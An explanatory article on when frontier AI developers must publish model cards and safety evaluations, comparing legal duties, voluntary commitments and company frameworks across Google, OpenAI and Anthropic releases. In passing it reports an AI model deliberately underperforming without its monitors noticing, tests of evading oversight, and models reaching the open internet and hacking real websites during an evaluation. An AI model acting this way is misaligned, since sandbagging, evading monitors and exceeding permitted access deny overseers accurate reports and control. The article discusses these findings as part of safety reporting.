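# Whether a Model Card and Safety Evaluations Must Be Published Before a Limited Release of a Frontier AI Model

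## Model cards, safety evaluations and the stages of release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Developers seldom release such a model to everyone at once. Their own staff use it first, then outside testers, and after that perhaps a few chosen companies, or the whole public under a label such as "experimental" or "preview". By the time a developer sells the model as a finished product to any customer, it has usually published a model card, a public document that describes the model, its intended uses, its limits and its test results. There is no single answer to whether the developer must publish the card and its safety test results earlier, while access is still limited. California, New York and the European Union attach legal duties to different events, and companies' own policies use other triggers. People who argue about a particular release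 also often mean different things by "limited", "required" and "reported".

### From model card to system card

Model cards began as a way to address bias. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that developers attach a one- or two-page record to the trained models they release. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and the documents that came with such systems gave buyers little warning of such errors. The proposed card had nine sections: basic details of the model, intended use, factors that might affect performance (such as a person's skin type or the camera), metrics, evaluation data, training data, results broken down by group, ethical considerations, and caveats. Mitchell and colleagues wrote sample cards for a smile detector and a toxic comment detector. The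 scheme was voluntary, and developers could adapt the sections and withhold proprietary training methods.

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, and withheld the full version. It was the first well-known case of a developer keeping back a language model for fear of misuse. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that the company was worried about fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. OpenAI released the smallest of four sizes immediately (124 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts), then 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. In the meantime, four research institutions studied the model under a non-commercial legal agreement or through a secure interface. In May the company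 also published a collection of texts generated by all four sizes, including the two it had not yet released, so that others could learn to detect them. It monitored public forums and found talk of misuse but no direct misuse, although Solaiman and colleagues conceded that state-backed groups would be hard to observe. By November, students had replicated the model. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, is quoted in The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. She thought the staged release was of little use for something so easy to copy, but possibly useful as a precedent.

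For some years, according to The Decoder, developers tested a model, added safeguards and then released it, and the system card became part of that routine. A system card is the longer form of model card that OpenAI and Anthropic use, with detailed safety evaluations and an account of the safeguards. The word "system" fits because customers rarely use a model without filters, monitoring and account checks around it. These documents are now longer than the two pages of the original proposal. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an online index of 28 recent cards from nine developers, lists the card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 28,000 words.

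A safety evaluation tests whether a model has dangerous capabilities, behaves badly or can be misused despite its safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026, includes all three kinds of test. OpenAI rated Astra's cybersecurity capability "Critical", a level none of its earlier models had reached. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. To test behaviour, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, and Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misconduct as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. To test for misuse, OpenAI measured resistance to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the model will read. The defence's success rate rose from 96.23 to 99.79 per cent.

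OpenAI also reported unfavorable findings. It found that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning, and that under adversarial test conditions it could deliberately underperform without its monitors detecting it. Few customers could have discovered this themselves, and they lack such findings when a developer releases a model before publishing its evaluations.

### Who has the model, and what the developer can take back

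*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places generative AI systems on a scale from fully closed to fully open. More open release lets more people audit a system and spreads power beyond a few rich companies, but it makes misuse harder to control. The usual stages of a frontier release follow this scale, though a developer may skip some or stop partway.

Internal use involves only the developer's own staff and systems, and outsiders may not know that the model exists. The developer can retrain the model, restrict it or switch it off at will. It can also widen internal access in steps. OpenAI kept Astra-based models to a restricted deployment before making them more widely available to staff as coding agents, and paused internal work that did not meet its new safeguards.

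In the next stage, the developer invites outside testers to examine the model, not to run a business on it. Before launching Gemini 3 in November 2025, Google gave early access to organisations such as the UK government's AI Security Institute and obtained assessments from specialist firms, according to *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, by Pichai and colleagues at Google. It held back Deep Think, a mode for harder reasoning, for some weeks longer while safety testers worked on it. At this stage, anything about the product can still change, including whether it is released. Under its general terms for early access, Google Cloud, the company's arm for business customers, does not guarantee release and may require participants to keep information confidential. Outside testers can therefore know a good deal about a model that the public does not.

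In a restricted release, users selected by the developer or a government use the model for real work. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 this way in June 2026, offering it to "a small group of trusted partners" at the US government's request, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). Anthropic had done much the same in April with Claude Mythos Preview, for which it published a full *System Card* (2026). The model stays on servers that the developer controls or supervises, so the developer can revoke a user's access or tighten the safeguards. However, Solaiman points out that the developer cannot fully monitor whether approved users share their screens or passwords.

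Some models never move beyond restricted release because the developer intends the restriction to last. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.2 to any customer but, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2* page, requires security teams to apply to a verification programme to use the advanced cyber capabilities of Claude Mythos 5.2. The analyst firm Futurum Group observed in *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all now restrict their most cyber-capable configurations to vetted users.

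A public preview is open to anyone, or to anyone who pays, and is labelled as provisional. Google uses two such labels for its Gemini models, "preview" and "experimental". Developers may use a preview model in real products, usually with tighter usage limits, and Google promises at least two weeks' notice before retiring it. An experimental model is typically unsuitable for real products, and its availability can change. The notice for preview models may be shorter in practice, since Google's release log dates the announcement that Gemini 3 Pro Preview would close only eleven days before its shutdown on 9 March 2026.

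At general availability, the developer offers the model as a finished product to any customer. For Google Cloud, this means the product is ready for production use and, where applicable, comes with a service-level agreement, a contractual commitment on matters such as uptime. The developer loses some freedom to change the model because customers build on it and expect it to stay the same. Google says its stable models "usually don't change". The developer can still withdraw the model, and Google Cloud permanently deactivates even stable models after their retirement date. In 2026, Anthropic apologised to customers when access to Claude Fable 5 became unavailable, and later restored it. Anthropic also changed that model's biology safeguards after release so that they blocked fewer harmless questions.

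A developer loses most of this control when it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone with strong enough hardware can then run a copy. The developer can issue a better version but cannot recall the old one, and Solaiman notes that users of a downloaded model can more easily weaken or disable its filters. Weights can also become public by accident. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion on a hosted service before releasing the weights, but they leaked twelve days after the hosted release began. A safety evaluation published after such a leak may still help people defend themselves, but it can no longer affect who has the model.

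### Three ways for a release to be limited

Developers and commentators call a release limited when few people have access, when the label is provisional, or when the product is unfinished. These conditions often don't coincide. Google launched Gemini 3 Pro "in preview" on 18 November 2025 and began rolling it out the same day to everyone in the Gemini app, which had more than 650 million monthly users, according to Pichai. Google's log lists no general-availability release for the model before its shutdown less than four months later. Its replacement, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was also a preview, and Google still listed it as one after releasing Gemini 3.5 Flash as a stable model in May 2026. A model can thus be open to hundreds of millions of people, and later be shut down, without ever becoming generally available. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, opened to the public as "experimental" in March 2025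 and reached a stable version that June.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) uses the same word much more narrowly, for a "limited preview" of a security model offered to selected users. A model released to a small audience is not necessarily unfinished. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are two configurations of one model and share a single card, Anthropic's *System Card* of 1 September 2026. Fable 5.1 is for general use, while Mythos 5.1 has fewer safeguards and is withheld from the general public for reasons other than immaturity.

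When a model card is due depends on which stage of release a company's promise or a law refers to. A promise to publish at general availability does not cover a preview, even one with hundreds of millions of users. If a law instead applies from the first outside customer, it may cover a release to a dozen companies.

### Required by whom, and reported to whom

A developer may have to publish because of a law, a promise or its own policy. Only the legal duty normally comes with an authority that can penalise a breach. A public promise, whether to a government or to the world at large, usually rests on the company's reputation. Company policy is weaker still in one respect, because the developer can rewrite it. Most frontier developers publish their policy as a safety framework, which describes how they test for severe risks and what they do at each level of risk. OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness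 Framework, and when it states that the framework "requires safeguards even for internal deployment" of Astra, it is describing a requirement of company policy. That requirement is for safeguards, so it does not follow that OpenAI had to publish anything while only its staff were using the model. A critic who says that a company "broke its commitments" by releasing a model without a card may be right about a promise and wrong about the law, or the reverse.

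Reporting a result can mean publishing it or sending it privately to an authority. OpenAI did some of both with GPT-5.6. Before the launch, it showed the US government its plans and the models' capabilities. It also told officials about the partners' participation, and on 26 June it published its preview card. Another developer could brief a regulator thoroughly and publish nothing. The state would then have a chance to intervene, but customers and independent researchers would have only the company's advertising to rely on.

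Evaluating a model is separate from publishing the results. Tom's Guide, in *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*, quoted OpenAI as saying that it uses evaluation results internally as one part of its decisions on safety and deployment. Some results must therefore exist before a release, even if a card does not. In August 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber to vetted users after assessing its cyber capability as "High", one level below "Critical", and The Next Web reported that the system card would follow. A missing card on the day of release is therefore poor evidence that nobody tested the model, though it does stop outsiders from checking how well the model was tested.

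A developer may revise a model card even after publishing it on time. OpenAI corrected some of Astra's health results on 22 September, nineteen days after launch, because it had misconfigured the original tests. On the same day it added an appendix on two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. By late November, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page listed a separate card for GPT-6 Cyber and several addenda for other variants. A rule that requires a card "at release" has to specify which of these changes count as a new model and which as an update to an old one.

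## Gemini 2.5 Pro: a public release labelled experimental

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card. It called the model "experimental" but also promoted it as its most capable yet. Google published a card 22 days later. By then, critics had accused the company of breaking promises it had made to the US government and at international summits. Google denied the accusation. The promises left room for disagreement about whether making an experimental model publicly available counts as releasing it, and whether a promised safety report has to be published on the day of release.

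### From launch to general availability

On 2 April, eight days after the launch, a spokesperson for Google DeepMind, the division that develops Gemini, told Fortune magazine that the company had tested the model before releasing it, and that model cards and a report with more safety information were "forthcoming". A week later, Google had published neither, and *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) described the omission as an apparent violation of Google's promises. Nolan and Kahn had also asked whether the British or American government's AI safety institute had examined the model. Google did not address the question, although it had given the British institute earlier generations of Gemini to test.

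Google published the card on 16 April. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) gives its length as six pages. The card, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (Google, 2025), began by stating that Google would issue a "detailed technical report" once per model family, and that the next would come after the 2.5 series became generally available. Google would also publish separate reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences", with one "coming soon". This policy set no date for publishing the card itself.

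Most of the April card described the model's design, its training hardware and its scores on capability benchmarks. Google also gave results for five automated tests of safety and tone, but only as changes from an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro 002. The new model's rate of breaking content rules was 3.6 percentage points lower in text conversations and 4.2 points lower when the prompt included an image. Google left out the older model's rates, so readers could not work out how often Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules. Google also listed tests under its Frontier Safety Framework among those it had carried out, but gave none of their results.

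Those results were in the version of the card that Google dated 9 May, 45 days after the launch. The card had grown to 17 pages, more than half of them about severe risks, and also covered an updated model that Google released on 6 May. Google corrected some earlier severe-risk figures in it, so it must have published a first set after 16 April.

Google tests its models for severe risks against "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without added safeguards. Below each level Google sets an alert threshold as an early warning. If a model stays under the threshold, Google assumes that models it builds before the next round of tests will not reach the critical level. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached no critical level, but it crossed the alert threshold for one, which is defined as helping with high-impact cyberattacks enough to cut the attacker's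 costs at least tenfold. On a new set of hacking challenges, the March model solved 6 of 8 easy tasks, 11 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones. Google thought a model might reach the critical level in the next few months, and said it was testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards.

The results in other areas were less worrying. Gemini 2.5 Pro often gave more detailed and accurate answers than its predecessors to sensitive questions about biology and radiological materials, but it could not reliably guide a person through the hardest steps of making a weapon. It passed two of five tests of evading simple oversight and two of eleven tests of understanding and exploiting its own surroundings. None of this would obviously have stopped the launch. But outsiders learned of the cyber alert only after the public had been using the model for at least three weeks.

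Google also restated some of the April safety figures after revising its tests. The March model's reported improvement shrank from 4.2 points to 0.8 on prompts with images, and from 12.6 points to 4.3 in following instructions safely. Its improvement in text conversations grew from 3.6 points to 7.0. Google warned that the old and new figures were not directly comparable. Changes of that size suggest that the April figures depended heavily on how Google had built the tests, which readers of the first card could not have known.

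Gemini 2.5 Pro became generally available on 17 June, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* page. That was 84 days after the public launch and 62 days after the first card. The promised technical report, Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), has the same date, so Google kept to its own rule. The report also covers 2.5 Flash and two older models, 2.0 Flash and 2.0 Flash-Lite. Ten days later Google revised the card again. The June version, *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, changed the model's name to reflect general availability and referred readers to the technical report for details of the architecture.

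| Date in 2025 | Days since launch | What Google published |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 0 | The model, without a card |
| 16 April | 22 | First card, without severe-risk results |
| 9 May | 45 | Longer card, with severe-risk results |
| 17 June | 84 | Technical report, on the day of general availability |
| 27 June | 94 | Card revised for the finished product |

### What Google had promised

In July 2023, Google and other leading AI companies signed voluntary commitments at a White House meeting convened by the Biden administration. One was to publish reports on all major public releases of models more powerful than the state of the art at the time. According to Nolan and Kahn, these reports were to include "the safety evaluations conducted" and "the results of adversarial testing conducted to evaluate the model's fitness for deployment". They were also to describe the model's significant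 limitations and its effects on societal risks such as bias. A company could leave out findings on dangerous capabilities if disclosing them would be irresponsible. That exception would allow Google to withhold the details of a bioweapons test, for example, but would hardly excuse it from publishing a report.

In October 2023 Google also committed to the G7's voluntary code of conduct, under which companies should "publicly report" what their advanced systems can do, where they fall short and what people should and should not use them for.

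Google made the third promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. It agreed to "provide public transparency on the implementation" of its safety evaluations, unless this would increase risk or reveal "sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Companies that could not publish details were still to share them with their home governments, which for Google meant the United States. The companies also agreed to explain "how, if at all, external actors" such as governments and academics take part in assessing their models. Google's silence about the two government institutes was hard to reconcile with that promise. The May card mentioned outside testers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but Google named none of them and reported only its own results.

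None of these promises was legally binding. Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, argued that if companies kept failing to meet their own commitments, lawmakers would have to write binding transparency rules. California has since enacted such rules in SB 53.

### Whether an experimental model counts

The experimental label matters mainly for the White House commitment, because it applies to "public" releases. The Seoul wording applies to evaluations at any stage of release.

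There is a case for treating an experimental model differently. Google replaced the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro after six weeks, and a long report on that version would have been out of date by then. A company that must finish a full report before any public trial might also run fewer of them, and so learn less about how its models behave outside the laboratory.

But the label had little effect on who could use the model. Google offered it through two public services, AI Studio and Google Labs, with some limits on use, and by mid-April was making it widely available to American college students. People who wanted to misuse the model could get access on the same terms as everyone else. Google's own statements also suggest that the March launch was a release. On 2 April, its spokesperson referred to tests that Google had finished "before the model was released". In the April card, Google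 wrote that it had held evaluations "prior to release" and that an internal council had "made release decisions".

Gemini 2.5 Pro also seems to meet the commitment's other condition, that the model be more powerful than the state of the art. Google advertised it that way, and in the April card it scored 18.8 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, against 14.0 for the best listed rival. But it trailed Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a test of fixing real software, by 63.8 per cent to 70.3. Nolan and Kahn thought the model "almost certainly" fell within the commitment, and on these facts they were probably right.

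Google has a better defence on timing. The promise to publish a report on every major public release sets no explicit deadline, and Google did publish one. But the White House text describes tests of whether a model is fit to deploy, and users who receive the results three weeks after deployment have already had to decide whether to rely on the model. If Google had completed the tests before launch, as it said, it could have published at least a summary that day. Google therefore has an arguable case that it kept to the letter of the commitment, but a much weaker one that it served the commitment's purpose.

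### The critics and Google's reply

Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate". It told Kahn and Nolan that a fuller report would follow when the final version of the model family became available.

When the card came, Bankston called it "meager" and saw in it a "race to the bottom" on safety and transparency as companies hurried their models to market. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, had complained the week before that AI companies were bringing products to market as quickly as possible and looking into their safety later, which she said nobody would do with a car or a plane.

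Bankston offered two explanations for the missing results. Google might not have finished its safety testing before launch, or even by mid-April. Or it might have finished and adopted a new policy of withholding the results until the model was available to all Google users.

Google's statements indicate that it had finished testing before the release, but its two model cards leave some doubt. In April, Google listed the severe-risk tests among evaluations it had held "prior to release". In May, it dropped those three words from the corresponding sentence and moved the severe-risk tests to a separate section, where it explained that tests of the earlier Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. If Google relied on those earlier results, it could well have launched the new model before testing it fully. But the change in wording may equally be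 editorial, and Google gave no dates for the tests, so it remains unclear whether they were finished before the release.

The other explanation fits only part of what Google did. In line with its rule, Google held back the technical report until general availability, but it published detailed severe-risk results by 9 May, 39 days before the model reached that stage.

Bankston also worried that "once per model family" meant Google would stop publishing separate results for versions it had trained further for special purposes such as coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original model. Google has done better on this than he expected. Google DeepMind's list of model cards includes separate cards for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, from August 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, from October.

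### Deep Research and GPT-4.1

OpenAI had a delay like Google's in the same months. In early 2025 it launched Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports on what it finds, and published the system card weeks later. Bankston counted such lapses together as failures by major developers to publish safety reports alongside their releases.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a safety report and said it did not plan to publish one. It explained that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", since OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks. The White House commitment partly supports this argument, because it covers only models more powerful than the state of the art. On that reading, OpenAI did not have to publish a report on GPT-4.1, but Google did have to publish one on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

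The argument is weaker as a guide to risk. A second-best model can still be more dangerous than anything its customers have used before. OpenAI promoted GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, and its evaluation of GPT-4o had found some risks, though below the level at which it would have withheld that model. Kahn and Nolan pointed out that without a report, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that level. OpenAI could publish promptly when it chose to. It released o3 and o4-mini on 16 April, the date of Google's first card, and had published a safety report on them by the next day.

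Because developers label their own releases and models, they can avoid publishing a report promptly by arguing about the stage of release, for example by calling it experimental, or about the class of model.

### Google's cards since the dispute

Google seems never to have published a model card for at least one model it released before Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Pro. Google DeepMind's list has entries for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.0 Flash-Lite but not for 2.0 Pro, which, according to a footnote, Google released "as an experimental model only".

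Google has documented its later previews better. In the list, the card for Gemini 3 Pro is dated 18 November 2025, the day the public preview began. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) says that it includes more essential information than earlier cards. The same month, Google published a separate *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) on severe risks. Under the April 2025 rule, a model that stayed in preview, as this one did, might have gone without a detailed report indefinitely.

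Gemini 3.1 Pro also had a card on its first day. TechInformed's *Google rolls out Gemini 3.1 Pro preview* reported that Google's cloud platform listed the model as a "Public preview" released on 19 February 2026, and cited test results from the card. Google DeepMind's list gives 19 February as the date of the card's latest update, so the card came out no later than that day.

The newest Gemini model, Gemini 4 Neon, followed in November 2026. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* announced that Google was opening the model to developers and paying subscribers that day, and referred readers to the model card for details. It also reported several safety results, including a 0.09 per cent rate of misaligned actions in Google's tests of the model as an agent. For models open to the public, then, Google now publishes a card on the first day, even when it calls the model a preview.

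Google has been slower to publish safety documents for restricted releases. On 30 September 2026 it gave Gemini 4 Argon only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts, according to Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, wrote that releasing such capabilities safely "requires a phased approach". The US government also had early access. On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) that developers, businesses and consumers could use the model. Google DeepMind's list gives the same date for the Argon card, but this is the date of the latest update, so an earlier version may have existed. Google's fuller *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is dated October, so it was published after the vetted experts had gained access.

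The Argon safety report is far longer than anything Google published about Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz counted 217 pages in the report and 14 in the model card. He found parts of the report frustrating because he could not interpret some of the scores and Google seemed to have picked comparisons that flattered Argon. Google wrote in the report that it had expanded its reporting because capabilities were advancing quickly and managing the risks required "greater transparency and accountability to the public". It also disclosed that, without safeguards, Argon might be approaching the critical level for cyberattacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro had set off an alert for that level the year before.

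Google used the same phased approach for Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October. The Indian Express's *What is Gemini 4 Carbon* reported that only selected cybersecurity companies could use it at first. Google DeepMind's list of model cards, which has entries up to 5 November, includes none for Carbon, though it may not yet show every published card. The small audience need not have prevented Google from publishing one. In June 2025, a week after Gemini 2.5 Pro became generally available, Google published a *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* (2025) for a robot-control model that only "a select group of trusted testers" could use.

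## What the developers' own safety frameworks promise

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe AI risks. Maginative's *Anthropic backs California's New AI safety Bill, SB 53* listed three that leading developers already had: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Meta and xAI published theirs in 2025. In these frameworks, the companies explain in some detail when they test a model and when they must add safeguards, but they are much less exact about when they will publish the results.

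### Five frameworks compared

The table uses the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy and 2025 versions of the other four. California has required large developers to publish a framework since January 2026, so the other companies may have changed or added to these promises.

| Framework | What triggers testing | Internal use and restricted release | What the company must publish, and when | Who decides |
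|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Each periodic Risk Report; a significantly more capable or riskier model between reports | Internal use counts if the risks "significantly exceed" those already analysed; restricted release not addressed | Risk Report every 3–6 months; analysis of a much more capable model when "publicly" deployed; analysis of a much riskier internal model within 30 days | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer; no exception procedure |
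| OpenAI, April 2025 | Plans to release a frontier model externally; a large advance in an internal agent; a major change in how a model is offered | Both can count | Results for "major deployments"; no deadline | CEO or a delegate, advised by an internal safety group; a board committee can overrule |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Regular tests against critical capability levels | Large-scale internal use counts for AI research risks | No fixed public report; aims to tell governments of serious unmitigated risks | Internal governance bodies |
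| Meta, February 2025 | Development and planned release of a frontier model | High-risk models stay inside the company | No deadline | Senior company leaders |
| xAI, August 2025 | Benchmark tests before deployment | Foresees giving some functions only to trusted users | Intends to share some results; no deadline | Staff assigned to each risk |

OpenAI's 2025 framework commits the company to testing agents that only its own staff use, if they substantially advance the frontier of capability. But it promises to publish results only for "major deployments", and it doesn't define that phrase or set a deadline. A restricted release might count as major because the model is powerful, or as minor because only a few dozen companies have access. The wording allows OpenAI to publish a model card on the day of release, as it did with the GPT-5.6 preview, or later, as it did with GPT-5.6-Cyber.

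OpenAI's rules on safeguards are firmer. A model rated "High" needs adequate safeguards before external release, and one rated "Critical" needs them during development as well. That explains why OpenAI applied the framework to Astra while only its staff were using the model. OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it would first have to acknowledge the change publicly.

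Google DeepMind reviews the safety case for a model that has reached a critical capability level before launching it externally. In September 2025 it extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach a critical capability level for AI research. The reviews are internal, and Google set no date for telling the public about them. Its report on Gemini 4 Argon went well beyond the 2025 framework's requirements, which did not include publishing the report before the vetted experts got access.

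Under Meta's framework, the company would not release a model whose risk it rated "high" and would stop developing one whose risk it rated "critical." It could do either without anyone outside Meta learning that the model existed. xAI set numerical limits for deployment. For example, its models were to lie in fewer than half the cases on a test of honesty and answer fewer than one in twenty of a set of harmful requests. xAI could meet these limits without publishing a model card at launch.

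In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) found no standard procedure for publicly reporting on models that developers use internally.

### When Anthropic has to publish

Anthropic has the most detailed publication rules of the five. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all models Anthropic has publicly deployed as of a "coverage date", which can be up to 30 days before publication.

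A Risk Report must also cover a model that Anthropic uses only internally if Anthropic has determined that the model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that "significantly exceed" those of models in an earlier report. (A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend, or acts in ways the developer would reject.) At a minimum, this includes any internal model that Anthropic is deploying for "large-scale, fully autonomous research".

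Anthropic must publish an analysis of a model's risks between reports in two cases. The first is when it publicly deploys a model that it judges significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed. The second is when it determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models already analysed, and it must then publish within 30 days.

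The 30 days run from Anthropic's determination, which has no deadline and may come well after staff start using the model. The rule also names only the two risks, so an internal model that was more dangerous only in biology would not trigger it. Even so, it is unusual to commit to a deadline for telling the public about a model that no customer can use.

Whether a restricted release counts is less clear, because Anthropic does not define "publicly deploy". Claude Mythos Preview had a restricted release under an earlier version of the policy. In its system card, Anthropic summarised the rule as applying to any significantly more capable model that it released, and it supplied the analysis. Anthropic's practice therefore suggests that a restricted release counts. But a company that wanted to delay publication could argue that a release to chosen partners is not public, and the text of version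 3.4 does not rule this out.

Anthropic does not promise in the policy to publish a system card at every launch. It mentions system cards as one place where the required analysis may appear, and notes that Risk Reports, unlike system cards, do not accompany each new model. Under the policy, Anthropic could release a model no more capable than its predecessor and publish nothing about it until the next Risk Report, perhaps six months later. A preview that opened and closed between two coverage dates might never appear in a Risk Report. In practice, Anthropic usually publishes system cards at launch, which is more than it promises in the policy.

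The policy has no procedure for granting exceptions. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve each Risk Report and decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. The officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation", which would presumably include what "publicly deploy" means. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other developers' models pose similar dangers anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's directors, must explicitly approve the report.

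Anthropic has more discretion over what it leaves out. It may redact a public report for reasons that include complying with the law, protecting its intellectual property, keeping dangerous information from the public and preserving someone's privacy. It must disclose that each redaction exists and aims to give a brief reason. At least 200 of its own employees receive the full text and can compare it with the public version.

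### How a Risk Report differs from a system card

A Risk Report describes the danger from all of Anthropic's important models together, including how well the company is controlling them, while a system card covers a single release. In the Risk Report, Anthropic must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risks, disclose where its safeguards departed from what it had described in the previous report, and review its decisions to put powerful models into internal use.

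Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026 and another on 14 August. The August report had a coverage date of 15 July. Only a week before that date, Anthropic had given itself 30 days after the coverage date to publish, and it used all 30. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long. He had been sceptical of such reports but changed his mind after reading all 186 pages, because Anthropic had disclosed alarming things that it could have kept to itself.

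Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff used an internal model called "Model 2" heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and that the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions that it does not intend to release. A rule that required only a system card at launch would therefore not have covered Model 2.

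Another disclosure concerned the company's conduct. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the filters were off for those chats for eleven months. A model card about how a new model performs in tests could easily omit such a lapse, even though it affects how far outsiders should trust the safeguards the card describes.

Anthropic also argued for an overall level of risk. For misalignment, it divided the danger into three parts: misalignment it knew about, unknown misalignment that would show up across many situations, and unknown misalignment that would appear only in particular circumstances. It broke each part into three factors:

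expected harm = probability that the misalignment occurs × harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Anthropic then argued that at least one factor was small in each case. For instance, it claimed that misalignment across many situations was very unlikely because its tests and experience with earlier models would probably have revealed it. This reasoning supported a "very low" risk rating, the same rating Anthropic had given in February, but the company chose "low" because it was unsure of its reasoning.

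Mowshowitz accepted the formula as a way to keep track of the terms but doubted its usefulness, since nobody knows how to measure them. He was also unconvinced that Anthropic would notice serious misbehaviour. In one evaluation, he pointed out, its models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. This objection matters because much of the company's case depends on catching a misaligned model before it does great harm.

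Even a thorough Risk Report cannot replace a system card. The August report covered misalignment, automated AI research, and biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz found it odd that Anthropic left cyberattacks out of these core threats. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from general release mainly because of the model's cyber capability, and it reported tests of that capability in the system card. A system card may also include results that matter to ordinary users, such as resistance to hidden instructions in web pages, political bias, or the handling of conversations about self-harm.

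### The Frontier Compliance Framework

Anthropic wrote a second framework, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with SB 53, which requires large developers to publish an account of how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. It published the framework on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before the law took effect. Wu (2025), in *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law*, reported that Anthropic was the first major technology company to publish such a framework.

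Anthropic explains in its Responsible Scaling Policy why it keeps the policy separate from its framework for SB 53. The policy is voluntary and uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, while SB 53 defines the term with specific thresholds. Anthropic uses the separate framework to address legal requirements that go beyond the policy or differ from it. The same tests can serve both documents, and the Mythos Preview card included evaluations for each.

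The separation matters because SB 53 penalises a large developer for breaking the framework the law requires it to publish. If Anthropic missed its 30-day deadline for reporting on an internal model, it would break its Responsible Scaling Policy, but it would not obviously break its Frontier Compliance Framework unless that document contained the same promise.

Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, called the compliance framework a weaker alternative to the scaling policy. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Calvin objected that the framework has no binding provisions on internal deployments. Charnock and colleagues note that SB 53 does require developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use. But a company can describe how it manages a risk without committing to a deadline or a public report, and an enforcement authority would then have fewer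 commitments to enforce.

### How far the promises bind

Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect but has promised no notice period, so it could in principle loosen a publication rule on the day of a launch.

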